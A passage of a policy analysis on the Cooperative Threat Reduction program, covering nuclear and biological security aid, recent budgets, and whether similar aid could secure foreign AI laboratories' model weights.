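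The outside experts had clearer views on which kinds of security Russia had kept up:

| Kind of security | Experts' view of Russia after 2014 | What it suggests about the aid by then |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against outside attackers | Probably maintained | Russia would have paid for much of this itself |
| Protection against theft by insiders | Probably inadequate | The aid mostly paid for work that Russia would not have done |
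| Regulations | Improved, but with unknown compliance | Little, because some American help continued |

The last column is a judgment based on GAO's evidence. It fits what GAO had found twenty years earlier, when Russia was already paying guards but had no modern system for tracking its nuclear material. Russian managers still cared more about keeping intruders out than about watching their employees, although experts considered insiders the greater danger.

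This evidence is weak, especially as a guide to the 1990s. Russia could not always pay its weapons designers in 1993, but by 2014 it was wealthy enough to refuse American money as a matter of pride. A government that maintained its fences in 2016 would not necessarily have built them without help in 1996.

The aid had also changed what Russia needed to buy. The United States had spent more than $1 billion improving security at dozens of Russian nuclear sites, so Russia inherited working equipment and trained staff. Maintaining an alarm system is much cheaper than installing one. Between 2010 and the last American assessments, mostly made from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings for sites' ability to sustain their systems rose by about half, and the number of low ratings fell by about half. Even so, money for upkeep was among the six concerns the American teams raised most often in their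 final reports.

Russia's performance became harder to judge after 2014 because few Americans visited the sites. The best direct evidence about them dates from before then. Some of the better-informed assessments are classified, and GAO asked the CIA for information about threats but did not receive it.

The break is therefore weak evidence of whether aid freed Russian money for other uses in the 1990s. It does suggest that this risk grows as a recipient gets richer, since by 2014 Russia could afford much more of the work itself. Congress had good reason to stop paying for fences, but less reason to make exchanges between specialists so difficult, since they cost little and had let Americans see how Russia guarded its material.

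### Biological laboratories in Ukraine and China

CTR had already begun to spend money outside the former Soviet Union. In 2002 the Senate voted to let the program use up to $50 million there, but the House objected and the conference committee removed the provision. Congress later allowed such spending, and by 2013 the Defense Department was spending about as much outside the former Soviet Union as inside it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

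The program's main purpose changed too. Biological work made up nearly 60 percent of the Defense Department's CTR request for fiscal year 2016. That work had begun with dismantling the Soviet germ weapons complex, but it now involved making laboratories safer and monitoring disease, particularly in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. This was harder to explain to voters than cutting up missiles or destroying silos, which gave visible proof of disarmament, because a laboratory with better locks and freezers still contains dangerous germs.

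In March 2022, soon after it invaded Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The Defense Department said it had spent about $200 million in Ukraine since 2005 and had supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. These sites were meant to detect outbreaks and keep pathogens secure. Russia asked the United Nations Security Council that November to investigate, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten abstained.

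Some Americans were receptive to the accusation. On March 8, 2022, Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she was worried Russian troops might seize them. Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, presented her testimony as support for the Russian story. Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic member of Congress who became Director of National Intelligence in 2025, said that Ukraine had more than 25 American-funded laboratories and warned that the fighting could release deadly pathogens. Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, accused Gabbard of spreading Russian propaganda.

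Gabbard's warning about the fighting was reasonable, because a shell could release germs from an ordinary public health laboratory. That danger was a reason to have paid for better security. It did not support Moscow's charge that the laboratories were making weapons, and Russia produced no convincing evidence for that charge.

The dispute about laboratories in China began with a different kind of spending. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, had helped pay for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through an American nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, many members of Congress objected that Americans might have paid for research that caused it. Whether the virus came from a laboratory is still disputed.

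In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding foreign institutions' research on potential pandemic pathogens in "countries of concern." The department cut off the Wuhan institute the next year. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, in countries of concern, including China and Iran.

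The objection behind these bans is more serious than fungibility, because the American money might have created the danger. CTR pays to make existing germs harder to steal or release, so that objection applies to it only if better equipment leads a laboratory to take on riskier work. That is possible, and a sensible law would allow locks and safety training while banning the risky experiments. A member of Congress who hears only that the government is paying for a foreign germ laboratory may not make that distinction.

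### Pakistan's nuclear weapons

American help in securing Pakistan's nuclear weapons avoided almost all of these disputes because hardly anyone knew about it. In November 2007 The New York Times reported that the Bush administration had spent almost $100 million on this over six years. The program supplied helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, and trained Pakistani personnel in the United States. The money came from secret parts of the budget. The newspaper had known about the program for more than three years but had delayed its story at the administration's request.

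An open debate would have been difficult. Pakistan was enlarging its arsenal, and in 2004 its best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had confessed to passing weapons technology to other countries. Pakistan could hardly have met the conditions Congress was then applying to Russia, including forgoing excessive military modernization. The argument about fungibility also applied, though the sum was tiny compared with the billions of dollars in other American aid Pakistan was receiving.

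Secrecy also helped the Pakistani government. Many Pakistanis feared that the United States wanted to seize their weapons, so a public program might have been as hard to defend in Islamabad as it later became in Moscow. But Pakistan was reluctant to show Americans how or where it used the equipment, and Congress could not publicly press it to do so, as it had pressed Russia. The program avoided CTR's delays but also went without the audits and hearings that had exposed CTR's mistakes.

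### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

CTR now causes little open conflict in Congress, but it is shrinking. The administration requested $282.2 million for fiscal year 2026, and the House, Senate and final versions of the defense authorization bill all included that sum, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2025). President Trump signed the bill on December 18, 2025.

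For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for $221 million for CTR, a cut of 22 percent. The House Armed Services Committee approved that amount in a bill it passed by 44 votes to 12, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The Senate committee approved the same amount and passed its bill by 18 to 9, according to the Center's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* (2026). Only Democrats voted against the two bills, but they were voting on the whole defense budget, so their votes don't measure support for CTR. The sum is less than half of what Congress authorized for fiscal year 2004, even before adjusting for inflation, and about one dollar in every 5,200 of the national defense request.

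According to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (Daniels, 2026), Congress had not enacted defense funding for fiscal year 2027 as of August 18, 2026.

The Energy Department's nonproliferation budget has been more contentious. In March 2025 Congress cut it by $185 million, or 7.2 percent, and moved the money to nuclear weapons programs, as Liang (2025), in *Congress Cuts NNSA Nonproliferation Budget*, reported. The figures below, in millions of dollars, show the whole account and its Global Material Security program, which supplies equipment and training to protect nuclear material and catch smugglers:

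| | 2024 enacted | 2025 enacted | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole account | 2,581.0 | 2,396.0 | 2,284.6 | 2,367.0 | 2,389.6 |
| Global Material Security | 524.0 | 492.0 | 389.9 | 525.3 | 390.6 |

For fiscal year 2026, the House Appropriations Committee proposed cutting the whole account to $1.984 billion. It said the cuts would "reduce foreign long-term dependency on the United States," according to Nikitin (2025). The administration had also said it wanted to reduce risks permanently without making other countries depend on American money. Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, called the committee's cut a "big gift" for Iran, Russia, China, Belarus and North Korea. The final law provided $383 million more than the committee proposed, and gave Global Material Security $135 million more than the administration requested.

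The complaint about dependency resembles the earlier suspicion that Russia had not budgeted for the Mayak store because it expected the United States to pay. The complaint is a fair criticism of aid with no end date, and the Energy Department had tried to address it in Russia by training site staff to maintain their own systems. But a recipient may not take over when the aid ends. The experience in Russia suggests that it may keep paying for the protections it values and neglect the rest.

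Congress gave the Energy Department's nonproliferation account about $305 million in emergency money in three laws from 2022 to 2024 to respond to the war in Ukraine. The department helped protect nuclear power plants that Ukraine still controlled and secured 36 facilities that held highly radioactive sources. In June 2025 GAO recommended that the department plan how Ukraine would eventually take over the upkeep. Ukraine cannot easily do that soon while it is at war, and its reactors would remain dangerous if the money stopped.

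For 2027, the administration requested 1 percent more for the whole account but again sought a large cut to Global Material Security, this time of 26 percent. It said the program could use the extra money Congress had provided for 2026. Most of the increase elsewhere was for counterterrorism and responding to nuclear emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The administration also asked for 35 percent more for American nuclear warheads and the plants that make them, for a total of $27.4 billion.

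Both Armed Services Committees approved the amount requested for the nonproliferation account, but the House Appropriations Committee again proposed a large cut of $282 million, or 12 percent. Rosa DeLauro, a Connecticut Democrat, said this would make it harder to secure material that could be used in a bomb. Dan Newhouse, a Washington Republican, said the bill only "slightly reduces funding" and that "appropriations is a negotiation," according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear lawmakers protest nonproliferation cuts during bill markup*. He had some reason to expect a higher final figure, since Congress had rejected most of the House committee's cut the year before.

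The administration has also held back money for international organizations. Stricker (October 2026) wrote in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* that two leading nonproliferation agencies faced limits on American funding, although the State Department had said their work directly advanced national security. Koblentz (2026) reported in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

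The effects soon reached the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On November 23 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told member states that it was missing a quarter of its yearly budget of €83 million, largely because the United States had not paid (Deutsch 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The organization might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. The shortfall is about $23 million, roughly a tenth of the CTR request for 2027. Fungibility is a poor reason to withhold this money, because the OPCW is an international inspectorate and has no army on which to spend any savings.

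## The same objections applied to securing foreign AI laboratories

As of December 2026, no known American program pays for security at foreign AI laboratories, the companies and institutes that build the most capable AI models. The closest published proposals are for talks, shared guidelines or tighter control of computer chips, not funding. How the objections to CTR would apply to such aid must therefore be inferred mostly from the nuclear case.

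### What the aid would protect

The aid would protect an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Better protection would require substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, warns that data centers and supply chains that could withstand a determined government take years to build.

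Some useful measures are much cheaper. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, recommends limiting access to model weights to employees who need them and setting up programs to catch disloyal insiders.

A government might want a rival's weights protected because a third party could steal them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that a thief could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, then distribute the unrestricted version widely. If terrorists used a stolen model to help make a virus, the harm would be much the same whether the model came from California or Hangzhou. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publicly releasing weights that could help people build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat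 than theft by a rival superpower.

The theft of AI model weights is so far mostly a predicted danger. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways. The lack of a confirmed theft is a weak objection on its own, because senators voted for Nunn-Lugar in 1991 without a confirmed theft of a Soviet warhead. But those senators knew what a stolen warhead could do, while people still disagree about how much a stolen model would add to what a terrorist can already find.

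### Who has cited the nuclear precedent

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the most direct comparison with CTR. It credits the program with helping to contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia, and argues that the United States could similarly urge China to safeguard its AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run models. It proposes no payment. It also suggests an international agreement against publishing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist.

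RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites a different case as a precedent for making a competitor safer out of self-interest. During the Cold War, the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. With China, however, RAND thinks it is safer to avoid technical help and discuss subjects such as incident reporting.

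Others want technical work but not aid. Castro (2025), in *China, US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI*, cites American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear safety as a model for joint research and for tests in which experts try to make AI systems misbehave. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposes that American national laboratories help run talks with China. It suggests working with Britain and Japan if cooperation with China proves impossible.

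The nearest thing to an offer of security help abroad came from Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican who wanted to keep technology away from China. In the autumn of 2025 he asked the Commerce Department to work with Malaysia against the smuggling of American AI chips. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reports that he suggested giving Malaysian officials guidance and information to help them screen foreign investors. This resembles CTR's help with border and export controls more than its help with guarding Russian warheads.

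### Whether the aid would buy computing power

The fungibility objection applies more strongly to aid for a large Chinese laboratory than it did to most security work in Russia. Aid can normally free up at most the money the recipient would have spent on the same task, and in the 1990s Russia had little to spend on modern controls. A rich company that sells access to its models has the money and a commercial reason to guard them.

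In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited a report that Alibaba would spend more on AI than the $50 billion it had planned over three years. The whole CTR request for 2027, $221 million, would be little more than 1 percent of the planned spending for an average year.

If such a company planned to spend $300 million on security and received equipment worth $200 million, it could spend $200 million less of its own money and still be as secure as it had planned. *Superintelligence Strategy* states that leading AI companies spend the vast majority of their money on computing power, which largely determines what their models can do. The savings would therefore probably go to computing power, the use that American opponents would like least. Gerald Solomon could only guess whether savings in Russia had reached the army in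 Chechnya, but the link between an AI company's savings and its models' capabilities would be more direct.

American export controls would weaken that link. If a Chinese company cannot buy enough advanced chips at any price, another $200 million may not help it much. The company could still use the money to hire researchers or rent computing power abroad.

A company's wealth is also an imperfect guide to what it will spend on security. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, points out that a company will slow its own research and products if it tightens security while its competitors do not. It may also face no consequences for poor security if the public never learns of a break-in, even though the theft harms others. Brundage was writing about AI companies in general, but the same pressures should apply in China.

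A laboratory might therefore buy good defenses against outside hackers and neglect measures that inconvenience its own researchers, much as Russia seems to have neglected protection against insider theft after American aid ended. Aid for the neglected measures would free up less of the laboratory's money, because it would have spent little on them itself. But when a measure slows research, providing the equipment for free does not solve that problem, and the laboratory may leave the equipment unused.

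Warning foreign laboratories about particular hackers would free almost none of their money for other uses, because they cannot buy such warnings. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that AI developers lack the classified information about threats that governments have. But a warning can reveal how American agencies learned of the threat, so they would be more reluctant to share one with a Chinese company than to send it security equipment such as fencing.

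This objection is much weaker if the laboratory is in an allied country. The United States has little reason to fear that a British or Japanese company will use the money it saves on security to buy more computing power, though American competitors might complain about the subsidy.

### Whether better locks would keep out American spies

A foreign laboratory could divert American equipment to a military project that Washington had not agreed to protect. Inspectors could check for the equipment by serial number, as they did in Russia, but they could not track the methods that the laboratory's staff had learned.

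A bigger problem is that security measures that stop criminals would also obstruct American intelligence agencies, even if the laboratory used everything it was given as agreed. A fence around a Russian warhead store did not prevent satellites from photographing missile silos. Satellites can also find a large data center, but they cannot show what kind of model is inside.

Some American strategists want to keep open the option of stealing Chinese AI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organization in Washington, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal artificial general intelligence (AGI) if China gets it first. AGI means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. The paper also says that American resources should not aid China's AI development. A government that followed this advice could hardly pay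 to guard Chinese weights, since it might later want to take them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* tries to avoid the conflict by recommending security that can stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but not the most capable governments. It describes protection against a superpower as implausible, and its plan for deterring a dangerous AI project depends on rivals being able to spy on and sabotage it.

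This compromise is coherent, but it would be hard to deliver as aid. Restricting access to weights and vetting employees hinders both a terrorist's accomplice and an American agent. A criminal group may also have a government's help. Beijing would also have to accept security that Washington had deliberately limited.

Beijing would have good reason to distrust American equipment. The same paper proposes chips that report their location and disable themselves if someone moves them to an unauthorized area. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) also discusses the danger of hidden access to shared systems. Russia kept Americans out of its warhead storage sites for years even though it wanted American fences, and a Chinese company that could afford its own security would have less reason to let them in.

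The RAND commentary raises another concern. The United States withheld permissive action links from Pakistan because officials feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control of them. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory that trusted its security might take on military work it would otherwise consider too risky. RAND makes this argument about technology that makes AI systems themselves safer, so applying it to the security of model weights is an inference. The concern seems less serious for weights, because a poorly guarded laboratory can already do dangerous work.

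### What a President could certify

The record at Shchuch'ye suggests that conditions on aid work best when the recipient can meet them with a simple act that Americans can check. Some conditions on a laboratory would pass this test, but checking others would mean exposing its secrets:

| Possible condition | How Americans could check it | What the laboratory would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| It installed the equipment | Visit the site and compare serial numbers | The layout of the building |
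| Few employees can copy the weights | Examine its access records | Its staff and the design of its systems |
| Its defenses can stop a skilled criminal group | Hire specialists to try to break in | Its weak points |
| It does no military work with the model | No reliable method | Its customers and possibly state secrets |
| Nobody has stolen a copy | No reliable method | Even full access might not settle the question |

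The table is a judgment based partly on the nuclear record. The first condition is the easiest to certify, but American inspectors in Russia could count the armored blankets without knowing how Russia had used them. A President would learn the most about security from the third condition, but it would also show Americans how to break in, so a laboratory would probably insist on testers from its own country or a neutral one.

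Similar problems limited cooperation on nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of research on the comparison, describes a finding that sharing the more complex safety and security technologies takes a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. A country can supply padlocks and fences without that trust, but to advise another country on protecting a particular computer system, it has to know how the system works.

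Researchers have suggested ways to check compliance while revealing less. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes AI inspectors that would examine a laboratory's code on site and report only whether the laboratory was keeping its promises. The paper calls the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspectors' software. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that special hardware holding the weights could show who had access to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that relies on tracking chips because the two sides do not trust each other. Inspectors can count chips, but the count does not show whether anyone has copied the weights.

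Congress would also have to decide whether to judge the AI company or its government. Under CTR, the President certified the Russian government, which owned the weapons. Conditions on human rights or arms control would punish a Chinese company for government policies it could not change, even if it kept every promise about its security. If the law judged only the company, however, Congress would be helping a business whose government might demand its models for the military.

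### Whether Americans would be safer

CTR's supporters could say that a missile aimed at the United States was a threat whoever owned it. Model weights are not aimed at anyone, so American money spent on securing them would prevent an attack only if a thief could otherwise steal the weights, run the model, and use it to do something that other available models could not help with.

This last step is doubtful because Chinese companies already publish many of their best models. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) includes DeepSeek-v4 and Kimi-K2.5 among its examples of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by only months. Securing DeepSeek's laboratory would not protect weights that are already on the internet. Security aid makes sense only for closed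 models, and protecting a closed model loses much of its value when someone publishes an equally capable one.

China is moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*. That would leave more weights worth guarding. But a government that forbids companies from publishing weights would probably also order them to prevent theft, so the companies would spend more on security even without American help.

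The objects that CTR protected differ from weights in other ways that matter for aid:

| | Soviet weapons and fissile material | Closed model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of a theft | An accurate inventory comes up short | The original stays in place |
| Chance of recovery | Police can seize the material | Nobody can be sure of deleting every copy |
| Duty to give it up | Treaties required Russia to scrap launchers and chemical weapons | None |
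| Usual owner | A government | Often a private company |
| How long it stays dangerous | Decades for fissile material | Perhaps until an equally capable model is public |

The first two differences favor paying for protection early, because there may be no second chance after a theft. Without a treaty duty, opponents could not argue, as Duncan Hunter did, that the recipient had already promised to do the work at its own expense, but supporters could not point to a shrinking arsenal either. CTR's defenders could count destroyed missiles, while a successful AI program would leave every model in use, and its supporters could cite only the absence of thefts.

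Private ownership of the laboratories would make it harder for supporters to rebut the charge that the spending is foreign aid. The company would benefit directly from the protection of its most valuable product, and it might compete with American companies for customers. The program could hire American contractors, as CTR did, but an American AI company could still object that taxpayers were paying to protect its competitor.

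Opponents could also ask why American laboratories were not being guarded first. Arnold calls the security of American AI research dangerously inadequate, and The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls for the government to help American companies keep their models from China. Critics complained in 1991 that Congress should help Americans first. That complaint would be more pointed here, because American laboratories need the same kind of protection that the foreign ones would receive.

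### The political climate in Washington

Congress has long restricted cooperation with China even on subjects far less sensitive than AI. Since 2011, a provision in appropriations laws known as the Wolf Amendment, after the Virginia Republican Frank Wolf, has barred NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorizes it. Later versions let NASA proceed if it certifies that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. Aid to an AI laboratory could not easily meet that standard, because its purpose would be to transfer security technology.

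Recent bills address AI directly. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would bar Americans from AI research and development with Chinese organizations. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (CNAS 2026). Opposition to CTR was never this united, and even Solomon's amendment split both the House and his own party. Lawmakers trying to protect model weights have focused on American ones. A Senate bill described by ExecutiveGov would have the National Security Agency write guidance on keeping foreign intruders out of advanced AI systems.

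Much of the anger concerns distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Yusuf Mahmood wrote in testimony for the same April hearing as Chan's that Chinese developers use fraudulent accounts to ask American models huge numbers of questions and then train on the answers. That month OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said they would share information about such campaigns, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, or FDD (2026). In a memorandum of April 23, the White House accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

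Mahmood wrote that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, and that DeepSeek had used the method to create its R1 model. An AI version of Nunn-Lugar would probably have to help DeepSeek, so opponents could tell any member of Congress who voted for it that the money was protecting models partly built from American ones.

Distillation is different from stealing weights, and not everyone accepts that it is theft. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies signed a letter that distinguished distillation from unlawful misappropriation and rejected a ban on open weights, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*. Just Security reports research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of the original's ability while losing some of its safeguards. The accusation of distillation makes aid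 to Chinese laboratories politically toxic, but this research suggests it is also a reason to worry about where their models end up.

Some opponents reject even measures that fall far short of aid. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a research organization in Virginia, called AI arms control a disastrous mistake. It saw China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to build a rival to the British and American institutes that test AI models. The United States is cooperating with other governments on AI security, but largely against China. In November 2026 it and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

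### The case for limited cooperation

Even so, the two governments have begun to talk about the danger that would justify such aid. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they discussed a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from dangerous non-state groups, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

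In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). But the Washington summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), and President Trump was publicly rejecting limits on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

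Chan makes the fullest case for cooperation in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue. He proposes three steps for the United States and China. They would agree on common safety guidelines, so that a terrorist refused by one country's models could not turn to the other's. They would share information about people who had tried to misuse AI. They would set up emergency lines, partly so that a group could not start a crisis by making its attack look like the other government's.

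Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor, writes that preventing such harm is "not a concession to geopolitical rivals" but a matter of shared security. Qi wants cooperation to start with small, specific tasks and build trust through practice. He also wants it to leave room for economic development, which could cause disputes because Washington restricts China's access to chips. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supports Chan's ideas but doubts that they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technologies against one another.

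Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers an agenda that includes model theft too ambitious for the next round of talks. It recommends regular exchanges between government experts on assessing and reducing risks, without requiring either side to trade concessions. This would avoid the linkage that repeatedly threatened CTR, although an American President could still cancel the meetings over Taiwan or trade.

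Proposals for talks and shared best practices largely escape the objections to CTR because they involve almost no aid. A meeting does not free up money for a laboratory to spend on computing power, and general advice on limiting access to weights would reveal little if American agencies had already published it. But talks do not install safeguards, so if a Chinese laboratory knows what it should do and will not pay for it, a best-practice protocol will not make its weights more secure.

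Talks may still matter if a more serious danger appears. RAND partly credits earlier contact between American and Soviet experts for the successful sharing of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, and says that the lack of such contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. It therefore recommends getting to know Chinese specialists now, before either government needs the other's help.
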